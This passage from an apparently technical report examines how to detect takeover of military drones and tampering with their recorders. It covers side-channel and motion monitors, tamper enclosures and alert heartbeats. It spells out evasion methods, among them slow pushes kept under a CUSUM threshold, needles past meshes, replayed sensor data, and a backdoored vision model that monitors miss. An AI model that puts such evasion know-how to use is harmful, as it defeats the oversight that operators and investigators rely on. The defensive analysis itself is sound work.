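| Linux board running five test programs | Flooded another computer with traffic, or encrypted data | Over 99.9% | None |
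| Robotic arm | Changed the speed of its motors at random | Over 98.2% of 1,000 | Under 0.2% of 1,000 clean runs |

The receiver and a hand-made coil cost about $35, and a setup that worked from a metre away cost $100 to $200, not counting the computer that analysed the signal.

Harmless differences between devices caused the monitor more trouble than the attacks did. When Zajic and colleagues trained it on one circuit board and used it on 30 boards of the same model, 13 of them set off false alarms almost every time because their clocks ran at slightly different speeds. In a 24-hour test, the office heating schedule changed a board's clock frequency enough to spoil detection for hours. The team solved both problems by having the monitor measure the actual clock frequency and adjust for it. This correction would be harder on a drone that climbs from a hot runway into freezing air, because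 the temperature would change more than it does in an office.

### From one foot to 600 feet

According to the project's summary, the team evaluated CAMELIA at 1, 3, 10 and 600 feet and met or exceeded all of DARPA's targets. The malware tests that the final report describes in detail took place at much shorter range than 600 feet. With a directional antenna about a metre wide, the monitor detected every traffic flood and every encryption attack from 3, 4 and 5 metres (about 10 to 16 feet), without a false alarm.

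At longer distances, the published measurements test whether the signal can be received, which is easier than detecting malware. In one of the project's outdoor tests, a receiver could still pick up a small board's activity from about 200 metres, but the signal was roughly 100,000 times weaker than at 1 metre. Sangodoyin, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Monitoring and Propagation Modeling of EM Side-Channel Signals*, could distinguish all seven stages of a test program from 25 metres away indoors, and from 8 metres through a wall. They knew which program was running, and nobody had tampered with it. A few hundred unexpected instructions would be much harder to detect in such a weak signal.

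Range hardly matters on the drone, where the coil could sit a few centimetres from the mission computer's processor. It matters more to an enemy trying to learn what the computer is doing from the same emissions. Armed forces shield sensitive equipment to prevent this, but the shield would also keep the emissions from reaching a coil outside it. The coil would have to go inside the shield, with its own cable to the outside.

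### Comparing the signal with a dictionary

Many of the same researchers built a second monitor that examines the shape of the signal instead of its frequencies. Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, in *IDEA*, cut the training signal into short overlapping fragments, group similar ones together, and store one example of each group in a dictionary. A fragment covers 5 microseconds, or about 250 clock cycles on their main test board. In service, the monitor replaces each piece of the incoming signal with the closest dictionary entry and measures how badly the result fits:

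e(n) = (x(n) − y(n))²

Here x(n) is the n-th measurement of the received signal and y(n) is the corresponding value in the rebuilt signal. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of this error over the last 256 measurements passes a threshold. Averaging keeps a single glitch from triggering the alarm. Malware produces a larger error because, unlike approved software, it does not consist of familiar fragments.

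According to the paper's summary, IDEA detected all attacks from up to 3 metres away, with under 1% false alarms. The detailed results are less uniform, and the perfect scores came from three machines built around the Arduino Uno, a hobbyist controller with a 16 MHz processor, with the probe next to the chip. Each machine had 25 attacked runs and 25 clean runs.

The tests from 1 to 3 metres used a different board, with a 50 MHz processor. Khan and colleagues infected 424 of 2,009 runs on it. IDEA detected traffic floods and encryption almost perfectly, but small changes to the program's own code were harder to find. Catching all of them meant false alarms on up to 1% of clean runs for two of the test programs and up to 12% for the third. Only 22 runs contained such changes, so these figures are rough. A saboteur trying to avoid notice would probably choose a small code change over a flood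 of network traffic.

Radio noise also makes attacks harder to detect. The researchers measured how often the monitor would rate an attacked run as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would score 50%. The score was 99.6% when the signal was 100 times as strong as the noise, 95.2% at 10 times, and 67.4% at about three times. IDEA filters out noise at other frequencies, but a jammer tuned to the processor's clock could prevent an unshielded monitor from detecting attacks.

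### Processors that run AI

The results get worse on faster or more complex systems. In one CAMELIA experiment, the monitor had to identify the order in which a processor executed four instructions. It was right 92.8% of the time on a 50 MHz processor and 62% of the time on a 1 GHz one, although repeating the sequence once raised the 1 GHz figure to 97.8%. IDEA needed about 200 unexpected instructions for reliable detection on its simpler board and about 800 on a board that ran Linux, because the operating system's own activity makes the signal less regular.

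When several cores run at once, their signals also mix. The CAMELIA team trained a neural network to recognize each program in the mixture, and tested it on multi-core boards and an Alcatel phone. In these tests, it missed no malware and its false-positive rate stayed below 2%. However, the programs were small, such as one that counts bits and another that does basic arithmetic. When two cores ran the same program, the monitor could not tell which copy was infected, and the team accepted that it might miss some malware. The single-core version assumes that the device runs only one approved application, whereas a drone's mission computer runs many. The team expected that supporting several would take considerable work.

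The team counted false alarms per signal sample, not per run, and the rate for devices with one active core was 0.1% to 0.3%. Even a monitor that took only one sample a second would produce 36 to 108 false alarms in a ten-hour flight if each error led to an alarm.

*SideGuard*, by Arkannezhad, Aghanoury and colleagues, describes a method that needs no antenna. It uses programmable circuits on the same chip as the processor to time a signal as it passes through a chain of components. The signal's speed changes slightly when the processor draws more power, so the timing reveals what the processor is doing. The method detected malware with over 95% accuracy, and one of the test chips had a dual-core processor that can run Linux. It would add almost no weight to a drone. But the monitor shares a chip and a power supply with the computer it monitors. The design also assumes that an intruder with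 full control of the processor cannot reprogram the circuits next to it, which a buyer would have to check for each chip.

None of the malware tests for CAMELIA or IDEA involved a graphics processor or a neural network that finds vehicles in video. Such a network might be fairly easy to monitor in one respect, since it performs much the same calculations in the same order for every frame. But this regularity would also hide some attacks, such as replacing the drone's model with another of the same design, because the processor would run the same instructions on different numbers. Changing "bus" to "military truck" might take far fewer than 800 instructions. The intruder's other work at 14:07, such as finding an old camera frame and saving it over the real one, would take longer and be easier to detect.

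The syringe pump had a similar weakness. An attacker could change the dose without changing the code, and the syringe would move for a longer or shorter time. CAMELIA could detect this by timing the movement, but only if it had the correct dose for comparison.

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed attaching emission monitors to military drones for arms control. The monitors would show whether anyone had altered a drone's software after inspectors approved it. Mittelsteadt cautioned that engineers still had to establish whether this was technically viable. For now, the evidence better supports monitoring a drone's simpler parts, such as its flight controller. The flight controller repeats a small set of tasks many times a second, so it is much more like the devices in these tests than the mission computer is.

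### Comparing motion with orders

A motion monitor ignores the software and watches the aircraft. It takes the orders that the drone has received and uses a model of the drone's weight, thrust and drag to predict how it will move over the next second. Then it measures how the drone actually moved. The difference is called the residual:

rₜ = measured motion − predicted motion

Each prediction starts from the latest measured position, so an old error does not carry over into the next residual. One large residual means little, because a gust of wind can cause it. The monitor therefore keeps a running total, which engineers call a cumulative sum:

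Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − d)

The allowance d covers the error expected in normal flight. The total Sₜ can't fall below zero, so an hour of calm flying can't offset errors that an attacker causes later. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold T.

Suppose the drone's monitor checks once a second with d = 1.5 metres and T = 10 metres, and an intruder starts pushing the drone 4 metres off its predicted path every second.

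| Second | Residual | Running total | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 m | 0 + 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 m | No |
| 2 | 4 m | 2.5 + 4 − 1.5 = 5 m | No |
| 3 | 4 m | 5 + 4 − 1.5 = 7.5 m | No |
| 4 | 4 m | 7.5 + 4 − 1.5 = 10 m | No, because 10 does not exceed 10 |
| 5 | 4 m | 10 + 4 − 1.5 = 12.5 m | Yes |

A single gust that moves the drone 7 metres raises the total to only 5.5. If the residuals then return to 0.5 metres, the total drops by 1 each second and reaches zero after six seconds.

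Whether this method detects a takeover depends on which orders the monitor uses to predict the drone's motion. An intruder on the mission computer can send false waypoints to the flight controller, which will follow them. If the monitor bases its predictions on the flight controller's commands to the motors, the drone moves as predicted and the residuals stay small. To detect the diversion, the monitor needs the operator's original orders, copied from the radio before they reach the mission computer.

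### Three ways to build it into a vehicle

In 2018, Hongjun Choi and colleagues at Purdue University applied the idea to eleven robotic vehicles, including four-rotor and six-rotor drones and ground rovers. They checked control invariants, which are relationships between a vehicle's orders and its motion that hold as long as it works normally. The checks detected attacks on the sensors, the signals to the motors and the control settings, and took very little computing time. The team put the checks inside the vehicle's own control program, which works against the threat they had in mind, someone outside the vehicle who deceives its sensors. But an intruder with full control of the computer running that program could remove the checks.

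SAVIOR, which Raul Quinonez and colleagues presented in 2020, uses more accurate models of how vehicles move and a cumulative sum like the one above. The team tested it on two widely used open-source controllers, one for aircraft and one for ground vehicles. Better predictions make normal residuals smaller, so engineers can choose a smaller allowance d, which limits what an attacker can do without being detected.

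M2MON, from Arslan Khan and colleagues in 2021, protects the check from the operating system. It runs in the processor's more privileged layer, as OmniLog does, and intercepts all communication between the software and the sensors and motors. It has fewer than 4,000 lines of code, compared with about 3 million in the operating system it monitored, and it added 8.85% to running time. Like a recorder in the same layer, it would fail if an intruder found a flaw in its code or if the shared processor lost power.

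### Why the readings need their own path

A monitor can be deceived if it gets its readings from a compromised system, as happened with Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Ralph Langner, a German security researcher who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it raised the pressure inside the centrifuges. The sensors worked correctly throughout, but their readings passed through a controller that the malware had taken over, so the operators saw normal readings.

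If the drone's motion monitor got its position data from the mission computer, an intruder who controlled that computer could feed the monitor a recording of straight and level flight. The monitor would compare the recording with orders for straight and level flight, and the residuals would be close to zero whatever the drone was actually doing. The monitor therefore needs its own position and motion sensors, or a splitter on the cable from the existing ones, placed before any computer that an intruder could control.

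Where separate wiring is impossible, the monitor can test whether the sensor readings are live by ordering a small, random turn and checking that the readings show it. A recording from earlier in the flight would not show the turn. Control engineers call this physical watermarking. The monitor has to choose the turns itself and send them straight to the flight controller, because an intruder who learned of them in advance could add them to the false readings.

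Monitoring a processor's physical signals can also detect this kind of sabotage. The CAMELIA and IDEA teams both used a Stuxnet-like attack on a soldering iron's controller. In IDEA's version, two added lines of code falsified the record of past temperatures under a certain condition. Both monitors detected every attacked run without relying on the temperature readings.

### Deceiving the sensors

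A separate cable protects a sensor's readings on their way to the monitor, but an attacker may be able to make the sensor itself produce false readings. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace such attacks to two weaknesses. A sensor may respond to signals outside the range its designers intended, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound, or to the wrong kind of energy, as when a microphone registers a modulated laser beam as a voice.

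The motion sensors in drones contain tiny mechanical parts that vibrate when sound hits them at the right pitch. The electronics then make things worse, because they read the sensor only at fixed intervals. A vibration at frequency f, read fₛ times a second, can appear as a much slower one:

fₐ = |f − k·fₛ|

where k is the whole number closest to f/fₛ. If the electronics take 1,000 readings a second, a tone of 20,001 Hz, which most adults cannot hear, looks like a movement that repeats once a second. That could pass for the drone rocking gently in the wind.

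Navigation signals can be easier to fake. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) explains that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so an attacker only has to transmit a false signal slightly stronger than the real one. The survey attributes the loss of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone to GPS jamming and false signals. Iran captured the drone in 2011 and gave a similar account, but US officials blamed a malfunction.

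Using several kinds of sensor makes deception harder. If false GPS signals indicate that a drone is turning east but its motion sensors register no turn, a monitor can detect the conflict. However, Xiao and colleagues conclude that neither combining sensors, nor feedback control, nor AI-based perception fully protects against attacks on sensor hardware. They also cite researchers who doubt whether many laboratory attacks would work in the field.

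For the drone, who the attacker is matters more than what laboratory tests have shown. Someone who broke in over the network from another country has no loudspeaker or transmitter near the aircraft, so they cannot easily deceive a sensor that the mission computer doesn't control. An enemy on the ground below might be able to. That enemy would also find it easier to cause a false alarm than to prevent a true one, because hiding a diversion requires deceiving every sensor consistently, while disturbing one is enough to make them disagree. If the drone's rule is to turn back whenever its sensors disagree, an enemy could use a cheap jammer to keep it away from an area.

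### Slow attacks

An attacker who knows the allowance and the threshold can also stay below them. With the settings from the drone example, a smaller push lets the attacker move the drone farther before the alarm goes off, and a small enough push never sets it off.

| Push per second | Alarm | Distance off course by then |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | After 1 second | 12 m |
| 4 m | After 5 seconds | 20 m |
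| 2 m | After 21 seconds | 42 m |
| 1.5 m | Never | 900 m after ten minutes, and growing |

In real flight, wind adds to the residuals, so a careful attacker would have to push more gently than this. Reducing d would also leave the attacker less room, but the monitor would then raise more false alarms on windy days. Where attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber true ones.

A better remedy is a second check over a longer period. A 900-metre deviation is easy to detect if the monitor compares the drone's position with the route the operator approved, instead of with the drone's position a second earlier. This works well for a drone with a fixed route. It is harder for a drone that searches an area and plans its own path, because there is no exact route to compare against, so the monitor can only enforce boundaries.

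### A false label breaks no law of physics

When the intruder changes the label at 14:07, the drone stays on its approved route and the camera turns as ordered, so every residual stays near zero. A motion monitor would miss this attack even with perfect sensors.

Monitoring only how an aircraft flies would also miss intruders who just want information. In 2011 a virus infected the computers used to control US Predator and Reaper drones from Creech Air Force Base. It recorded pilots' keystrokes during missions, which it could do without altering how the aircraft flew. Shrestha and colleagues report that the virus arrived on removable drives and survived repeated attempts to remove it. A sensor monitoring the ground computers might have detected an unfamiliar program, but those computers are much more complicated than the boards on which researchers have tested the method.

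An AI model that a supplier has tampered with is even harder to detect. Engineers train emission monitors on a device they believe is clean. If the model on that device already contains a hidden trigger, the monitor treats the tampered model's emissions as normal. When the trigger later appears in the drone's camera view and makes it ignore a truck, the processor may run the same instructions as on any other frame, so the monitor may detect nothing unusual.

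The saved camera frame is still better evidence of false labels and hidden triggers than an emission monitor's alarm. The monitor could help date the break-in, though, if it detected an unknown program at 14:00, for example, and sent the alarm to a separate recorder.

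## Detecting physical interference with the recorder

An alarm or camera frame saved on a separate recorder is only as safe as the recorder's case. A recorder that an enemy may capture needs sensors that detect someone opening it, drilling into it, freezing it or cutting its power. Freezing is a threat because cold memory chips keep their contents longer after losing power, so a thief who chills a recorder before unplugging it has more time to read its cryptographic keys.

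### Switches, seals and meshes

| Protection | What it reveals | How an attacker may get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Lid switch | Someone lifting the cover | Drill through another side |
| Seal or coating | An opening, but only when somebody inspects it | Remove it carefully and put it back, or fit a copy |
| Conductive mesh | A hole that breaks or joins fine wires wrapped around the electronics | Bridge the wires, or slip a thin needle between them |
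| Light sensor | Daylight or lamplight inside the case | Work in the dark |
| Temperature sensor | Freezing or overheating | Stay within the permitted range |
| Voltage sensor | Power cuts, and surges meant to make a chip malfunction | Use a pulse too short for the sensor to register |

Patient attackers have often defeated cheap protections. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, showed that he could remove and replace the seals on New Jersey's voting machines without leaving obvious traces. Researchers at Cambridge used a needle to bypass the tamper sensors in two payment-card terminals.

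A mesh is much harder to defeat, but it is expensive to make, and technicians cannot reclose it after opening it for a repair. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) compares two commercial modules that store keys. Amazon's has a hard metal case with a switch under the removable cover. IBM's has a mesh around the electronics, with voltage and temperature sensors.

Sensors made for a server room would also need different alarm thresholds on a drone. Air at high altitude can be colder than −50 °C, which might trigger a temperature sensor meant to detect freezing attacks unless the recorder has a heater.

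### Enclosures that generate the key

A mesh with an alarm needs constant power, even in storage. One alternative is to derive the key from the enclosure itself, using a physical unclonable function (PUF), a measurement of small manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce exactly. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a foil about 0.3 millimetres thick, with layers of electrodes whose capacitance (their ability to hold charge) varies slightly from one foil to the next. At each startup, a small processor inside the enclosure measures the capacitances and computes the key. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys two electrodes and removes about 80 bits of information from the measurement, so the processor computes the wrong key. An attacker who could only guess the missing bits would face about 10²⁴ combinations.

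*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) points out that the key does not exist while the device is off, so the owner can switch it off completely. While the device runs, the key is in its memory, so the design also needs a faster alarm. On a drone, a hard landing could dent the foil and change the key. This would lock out the recorder's owner as well as the enemy, unless the owner had kept a copy of the key.

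### Listening for a needle with radio waves

Wrapping a whole computer in a mesh is impractical. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how strongly radio waves travelled from one to the other at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. The waves reflect off everything in the case, so the pattern of strong and weak frequencies works as a fingerprint of the interior. For each frequency, the monitor compares the strength a in the original fingerprint with the strength b now:

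d = (a − b)² / (a² + b²)

If the strength drops from 10 to 9, d is 1/181, or about 0.006. If it drops from 10 to 5, d is 25/125, or 0.2. The monitor averages d over all frequencies and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

To test this, a robot pushed a needle 1 millimetre thick and 40 millimetres deep into a running server, through holes already drilled in the lid. The test ran for ten days while the server switched between idling and full load. The researchers had first taken 300 measurements of the undisturbed server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. With a laboratory instrument, the monitor detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions without a false alarm, compared with 90 to 108 positions when it used radio chips costing less than $5.

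These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. The team set the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in the same measurements that produced the figures, so a new ten-day run might produce a few. The team also left out about 50 positions that the antennas covered poorly, and suspected that the underside of the circuit board was another blind spot. A single measurement took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap chips. The monitor averaged ten measurements, so an attacker would have a few seconds before the alarm. Nobody had tried a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the waves less.

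Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a thinner needle, 0.3 millimetres wide and 20 millimetres deep, at 250 positions in a desktop computer. They also used a much narrower radio band, which is easier to license but carries less information. The movement of a cooling fan disrupted the monitor, so they placed a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, each with two settings, and tuned them until the fan hardly affected the signal.

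| Condition | False alarms | Insertions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, tuned reflectors, same threshold | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, tuned reflectors, new threshold | 0% | 23% |

At one measurement a second, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% means about 86 false alarms an hour, and responding to just one might erase the recorder's keys. Missing a fifth of needle insertions is less serious than it looks, because most attackers would have to move the needle several times or make a larger hole.

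The reflectors also help against an attacker who builds a replica of the computer, works out how a needle changes the signal, and transmits the opposite signal to cancel the change. If the monitor keeps changing the reflectors at random, the attacker does not know which signal to send. With this defense, fewer than 10% of needle insertions escaped detection in the best frequency ranges.

Both teams kept their measuring equipment outside the case, and neither tested a vehicle. A drone's vibration and temperature changes would probably disturb the signal more than a fan does.

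### What FIPS 140-3 and US anti-tamper policy require

FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, sets four security levels for modules that hold keys and encrypt or sign data. *Physical Security* (2024), a guide to the standard by the chipmaker AMD, summarizes the physical requirements.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
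| 2 | Signs of tampering that an inspector can see, and an opaque covering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure; sensors on covers and doors; immediate erasure of unprotected keys when they detect tampering; protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage |
| 4 | Sensors over the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and against deliberately induced faults |

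The module has to erase unprotected keys and passwords, meaning those an attacker could read directly, but the standard does not require it to erase an encrypted log. A certificate also covers only the module, so a recorder with a level 4 key chip may still keep its log on an unprotected drive. Buyers need to check the certificate's date as well, because NIST scheduled all validations under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026. FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from the 2012 edition of an international standard, which has a newer edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025).

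*Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a US Department of Defense directive last amended in December 2020, has a different purpose. It defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information, broadly the technology that gives US forces an advantage. The services must match the protection to the harm a loss would cause and to how exposed the equipment will be. People outside the program must evaluate the result, and the Air Force, which leads on anti-tamper, confirms that a system meets the requirements before it is exported. The directive does not specify any sensors. It also has no provision for preserving evidence, so a program could satisfy it with a recorder that destroys its own log.

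### From the first hole to the last message

Suppose the example drone crashes at 14:40 and an enemy technician starts drilling into its recorder at 15:20. A well-designed recorder could respond as follows:

1. The drill breaks a wire in the mesh. A small security chip, which runs on its own battery, registers the change.
2. The chip takes a second reading a few milliseconds later to rule out a glitch.
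3. If the drill has also cut the battery lead, a capacitor takes over.
4. The chip overwrites the keys that would let the technician read secrets. Each is only 32 bytes long, so this takes well under a millisecond.
5. The chip signs a final entry with the time, the sensor that triggered, and the number and hash of the last log entry. Then it erases the signing key too.
6. The recorder stores the final entry beside the log and transmits it if it has a working radio.

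The energy available from the capacitor is

E = ½C(V₁² − V₂²)

where C is its capacitance, V₁ its starting voltage, and V₂ the lowest voltage at which the chip still works. A capacitor of 0.01 farads that falls from 12 volts to 6 supplies 0.54 joules, enough to run a half-watt chip for about a second. That is ample for the keys but not for the data. Overwriting the 7.2 gigabytes of camera frames from a ten-hour flight would take 72 seconds at 100 megabytes a second, and a drive uses far more power than the chip.

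If the chip signs a tamper message before erasing its last key, that key stays exposed for a few extra milliseconds. If that is unacceptable, the chip can instead sign the message in advance, each time it seals a log entry. When it detects tampering, it can then erase every key at once and release the prepared message. A thief who stole that message could only use it to raise a false alarm.

A loss of power is harder to interpret. Staat and colleagues argue that a monitor must treat even a brief one as tampering, because an attacker could have altered the monitor while it was off. On a drone, that rule would erase the keys after many ordinary crashes, which are the events investigators most want to understand. A backup battery inside the protected case would make such erasures less common.

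### When the captor reads the log

Whoever captures a drone may be able to learn from its flight log where it took off and what it did. In October 2024 a drone carrying propaganda leaflets crashed in Pyongyang. North Korea's defence ministry said the flight log showed a take-off from the South Korean island of Baengnyeong at 11:25:30 p.m. on 8 October and leaflet drops at 1:32:08 and 1:35:11 the next morning (The Korea Times, *N. Korea claims S. Korean drone took off from western border island*, 2024). South Korea's military said it could not confirm the claims.

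*From Pyongyang drone flights to Marine's death* (Lee, 2025) reports that the drone unit's own records listed two drones as flying on 15 October, although one of them had crashed six days earlier. South Korean investigators later suspected that someone had manipulated the records to hide the crash, which would mean that North Korea's record of the flight was more accurate than the unit's paperwork. The unit's commander blamed "administrative shortcomings".

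The same data was also useful to an enemy. South Korea's special prosecutor believed that the recovered equipment held data on operational areas, flight paths and schedules, according to Asia Business Daily's *Contract Signed Between ADD and KAI Just One Month After Presidential Order*. In June 2026 a Seoul court sentenced former president Yoon Suk Yeol to 30 years in prison for ordering the flights. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026) reports that the court found the operation had exposed military assets to North Korea. Yoon's lawyers said they would appeal. South Korea had itself benefited from such finds. A North Korean drone that crashed in 2017 carried 551 photographs, 19 of them of a US missile-defence site, according to Shephard Media's *South Korea documents alien intruder*.

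In the second case, which involved an AI, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone had no antenna for contacting an operator, so no ground station could have recorded its decisions. Its small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that determined which kinds of target it would attack. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that readable code shows what the hardware was doing, which the presence of a chip alone does not prove.

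If Russia had followed something like the US directive, the experts might have found nothing readable. The captors in this case were also investigating the deaths of civilians, and no design can hide data from an enemy while showing it to investigators on the enemy's side. A design can still keep the data intact for someone else who has the key.

### Ways to protect secrets without destroying evidence

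| Method | What a captor can read | What an investigator can learn from the recovered recorder | What has to work at the moment of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole log | Nothing, if there is time to finish | Nothing | Sensors and over a minute of power |
| Erase the key, keep the encrypted log and a spare key at base | Nothing, if the erasure works | Everything that survives, with the spare key | Sensors and a fraction of a second of power |
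| Encrypt with a public key | At most the latest stretch of the log | Everything that survives, with the private key | Nothing |
| Send hashes away during the flight | Anything left unencrypted | Whether the surviving entries are unaltered | Nothing |

Public-key encryption uses a public key to encrypt data and a matching private key to decrypt it. The recorder carries only the public key, and the private key never leaves a vault. Because public-key encryption is slow, the recorder would generate a new random key every minute, encrypt that minute's frames with it, encrypt the random key with the public key, and erase the unencrypted copy. Someone who captures the recorder and defeats every sensor can read at most the current minute's frames. This method is the most robust of the four because it doesn't depend on a sensor triggering or a capacitor holding its charge.

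Public-key encryption leaves two gaps. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a false entry, so the log still needs seals made with keys that the recorder erases as it goes. The encryption also cannot protect anything the drone has to read in flight, such as its AI model and maps. The recorder's alarm should erase that data and the radio keys, provided that the force keeps its own copies of the model and maps for investigators.

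Sending hashes to an outside body would help in a dispute like the Korean one, although it does not hide anything. If such a body had held hashes of the drone's log from before the crash, North Korea could have published the log and anyone could have checked it against the hashes. Instead, outsiders had to decide whether to believe a government with an obvious motive to embarrass its neighbour.

Another reason to keep the encrypted log is that if drilling into the recorder erased it, the operating force could easily get rid of an embarrassing log and blame the enemy. Jamming alone might even be enough to erase it. Staat and colleagues argue that jamming their radio monitor gains an attacker nothing, because it triggers the tamper response. That holds for a thief who wants the keys, but if the tamper response erases everything, an attacker who wants the log gone would succeed by jamming the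 monitor.

### Flight recorders and nuclear seals

Aircraft flight recorders are designed primarily to survive crashes. Current specifications for airliners require the memory to withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. The case is bright orange, and an underwater beacon transmits for 90 days. Armed forces also use such recorders, and the US Army has a laboratory that recovers their data after crashes, as Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Scripps News gets exclusive look inside military black box investigations*.

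The designers of these recorders planned mainly for accidents and expected whoever found the recorder to want the truth. Over enemy territory, the orange paint and the beacon would help the enemy find it. Some manufacturers now appear to be adding cryptographic protection. NIST's *IUT list* (2026), which names products undergoing testing, has included the cryptographic module of a cockpit voice and flight data recorder from Acron Aviation since August 2026. Being listed does not mean that the module has passed.

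International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors seal nuclear containers and monitoring cameras in buildings that belong to the state under inspection, which then has months alone with them. One traditional seal is a small metal cap that covers the ends of a wire. Inspectors photograph random scratches inside the cap before fitting it and later compare the returned cap with the photograph, so a copy would need identical scratches. Electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and store the time of every opening. Both kinds are designed to show tampering, but they don't block access or erase data.

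That approach suits a recorder at its own base, where anyone who opens it probably works for the force under investigation. An outside body could fit the seal and keep the photograph. After a crash, a metal seal would be less useful, because the impact might break it even if nobody had touched the recorder. An electronic seal that survived could show when the recorder was opened. If it had stored an opening at 15:20, forty minutes after the drone hit the ground, investigators could rule out the crash as the cause.

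## Getting an alert to someone who will act on it

A sensor that detects a break-in is of little use unless someone with the time and authority to respond receives the warning and believes it. Suppose the coil beside the drone's mission computer detects an unfamiliar program at 14:00, as the intruder gains root access. The operator approves the false "military truck" at 14:07:31, so the warning has about seven and a half minutes to arrive. A radio message takes a fraction of a second, but the drone's only radio link runs through the mission computer, where the intruder controls what is transmitted.

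### A warning that the intruder cannot quietly block

The safest way to send alerts is through a second radio with its own antenna and battery, connected only to the monitor. Alerts are short, so this radio can be slow and light. If weight or cost rules it out, the monitor has to send its messages through the computer it is monitoring, where an intruder may try to forge them, replay old ones or drop important ones.

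A message authentication code prevents forgery, as it does for log entries, provided that only the monitor and the ground station hold the key k. For its n-th message, the monitor computes

tagₙ = MAC(k, n ‖ time ‖ status)

and sends the tag along with the message. The number prevents replay. A recording of "all is well" from 13:50 still has a valid tag, but the ground station has already received a message with that number.

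The monitor sends a message, called a heartbeat, every second whether or not anything has happened, so that the ground station can detect dropped messages. If several in a row fail to arrive, the ground station raises an alarm. The intruder could try to drop only the warning and let the reassuring messages through, so the monitor encrypts the status and makes every message the same length. The intruder then cannot tell a warning from any other heartbeat. The drone's existing health status does not give this protection, because the intruder's own program writes it.

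The designers have to decide how many heartbeats in a row must go missing before the system raises an alarm. If the aircraft sends one heartbeat per second and the radio loses one in ten at random, three in a row will go missing about three times an hour, but six in a row only about once in 13 days of flying. Waiting six seconds instead of three therefore avoids nearly all of these false alarms and delays a real one by only three seconds. In practice, losses come in bursts when the aircraft banks or passes behind a hill, so six in a row will go missing more often than this estimate.

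The alarm also has to stay on. An intruder who cannot stop a warning may try to cancel it with a message that the fault has cleared, and a busy operator may dismiss it. A latched alarm stays active until someone resets it. The reset can require a key that neither the mission computer nor the operator holds, but that a security officer at the drone's base might. The monitor has to store the alarm and check the reset itself, because otherwise the intruder could erase the alarm or fake the reset. The drawback is that after a false alarm, the drone stays under restriction until someone reaches the officer, which may take longer at night.

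### Jamming, hills and radio silence

A missing heartbeat is a good reason to suspect trouble in an office, but it is weaker evidence in war, where links fail all the time. Suppose jamming or terrain interrupts the heartbeat on one flight in ten, and an intruder blocks it on one in 10,000. Out of 10,000 flights, about 1,000 would lose the signal for ordinary reasons and one because of a takeover.

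Operators can narrow this down by comparing the heartbeat with whatever else the drone sends.

| What reaches the ground station | Likeliest explanation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Video and heartbeats | Nothing is wrong | An attack that the monitor cannot detect |
| Video but no heartbeats | A broken monitor, or someone blocking its messages | Interference on the monitor's own frequency, if it has a second radio |
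| Heartbeats but no video | A fault in the camera or mission computer | Jamming of the main radio only |
| Neither | Jamming, terrain or a failed radio | A crash, or an intruder who has cut everything to imitate jamming |

The second row is the most informative, because a jammer strong enough to block a small heartbeat signal would normally block video on the same link too. However, an intruder who understands this will cut both the heartbeat and the video.

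Forces also stop transmitting on purpose, since an enemy can locate an aircraft by its radio signals. The drone could then send one short burst every twenty minutes, at times that only it and the ground station know, but a takeover just after one burst would go unreported until the next. The monitor could break radio silence to report an alarm. The commander should decide before take-off whether to allow this, because even a false alarm would reveal the aircraft's position. During radio silence, the monitor can save its numbered heartbeats on the recorder, so that investigators can later tell a blocked message from one the monitor never sent.

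A drone that is out of contact for hours cannot alert a person during that time. The warning has to go to another device on board, such as the flight controller, which needs a rule for how to respond. The more often the alarm is right, the more drastic that response can sensibly be.

### Why most alarms are false

Let p be the share of flights with a compromise, d the chance that a sensor detects one, and f the chance of a false alarm on a clean flight. The chance that an alarm is real is

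q = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose an intruder takes over one flight in 10,000, and the sensor detects 99% of takeovers but raises a false alarm on 1% of clean flights. Out of a million flights, 100 are compromised and the sensor detects 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900, so only about one alarm in 100 is real.

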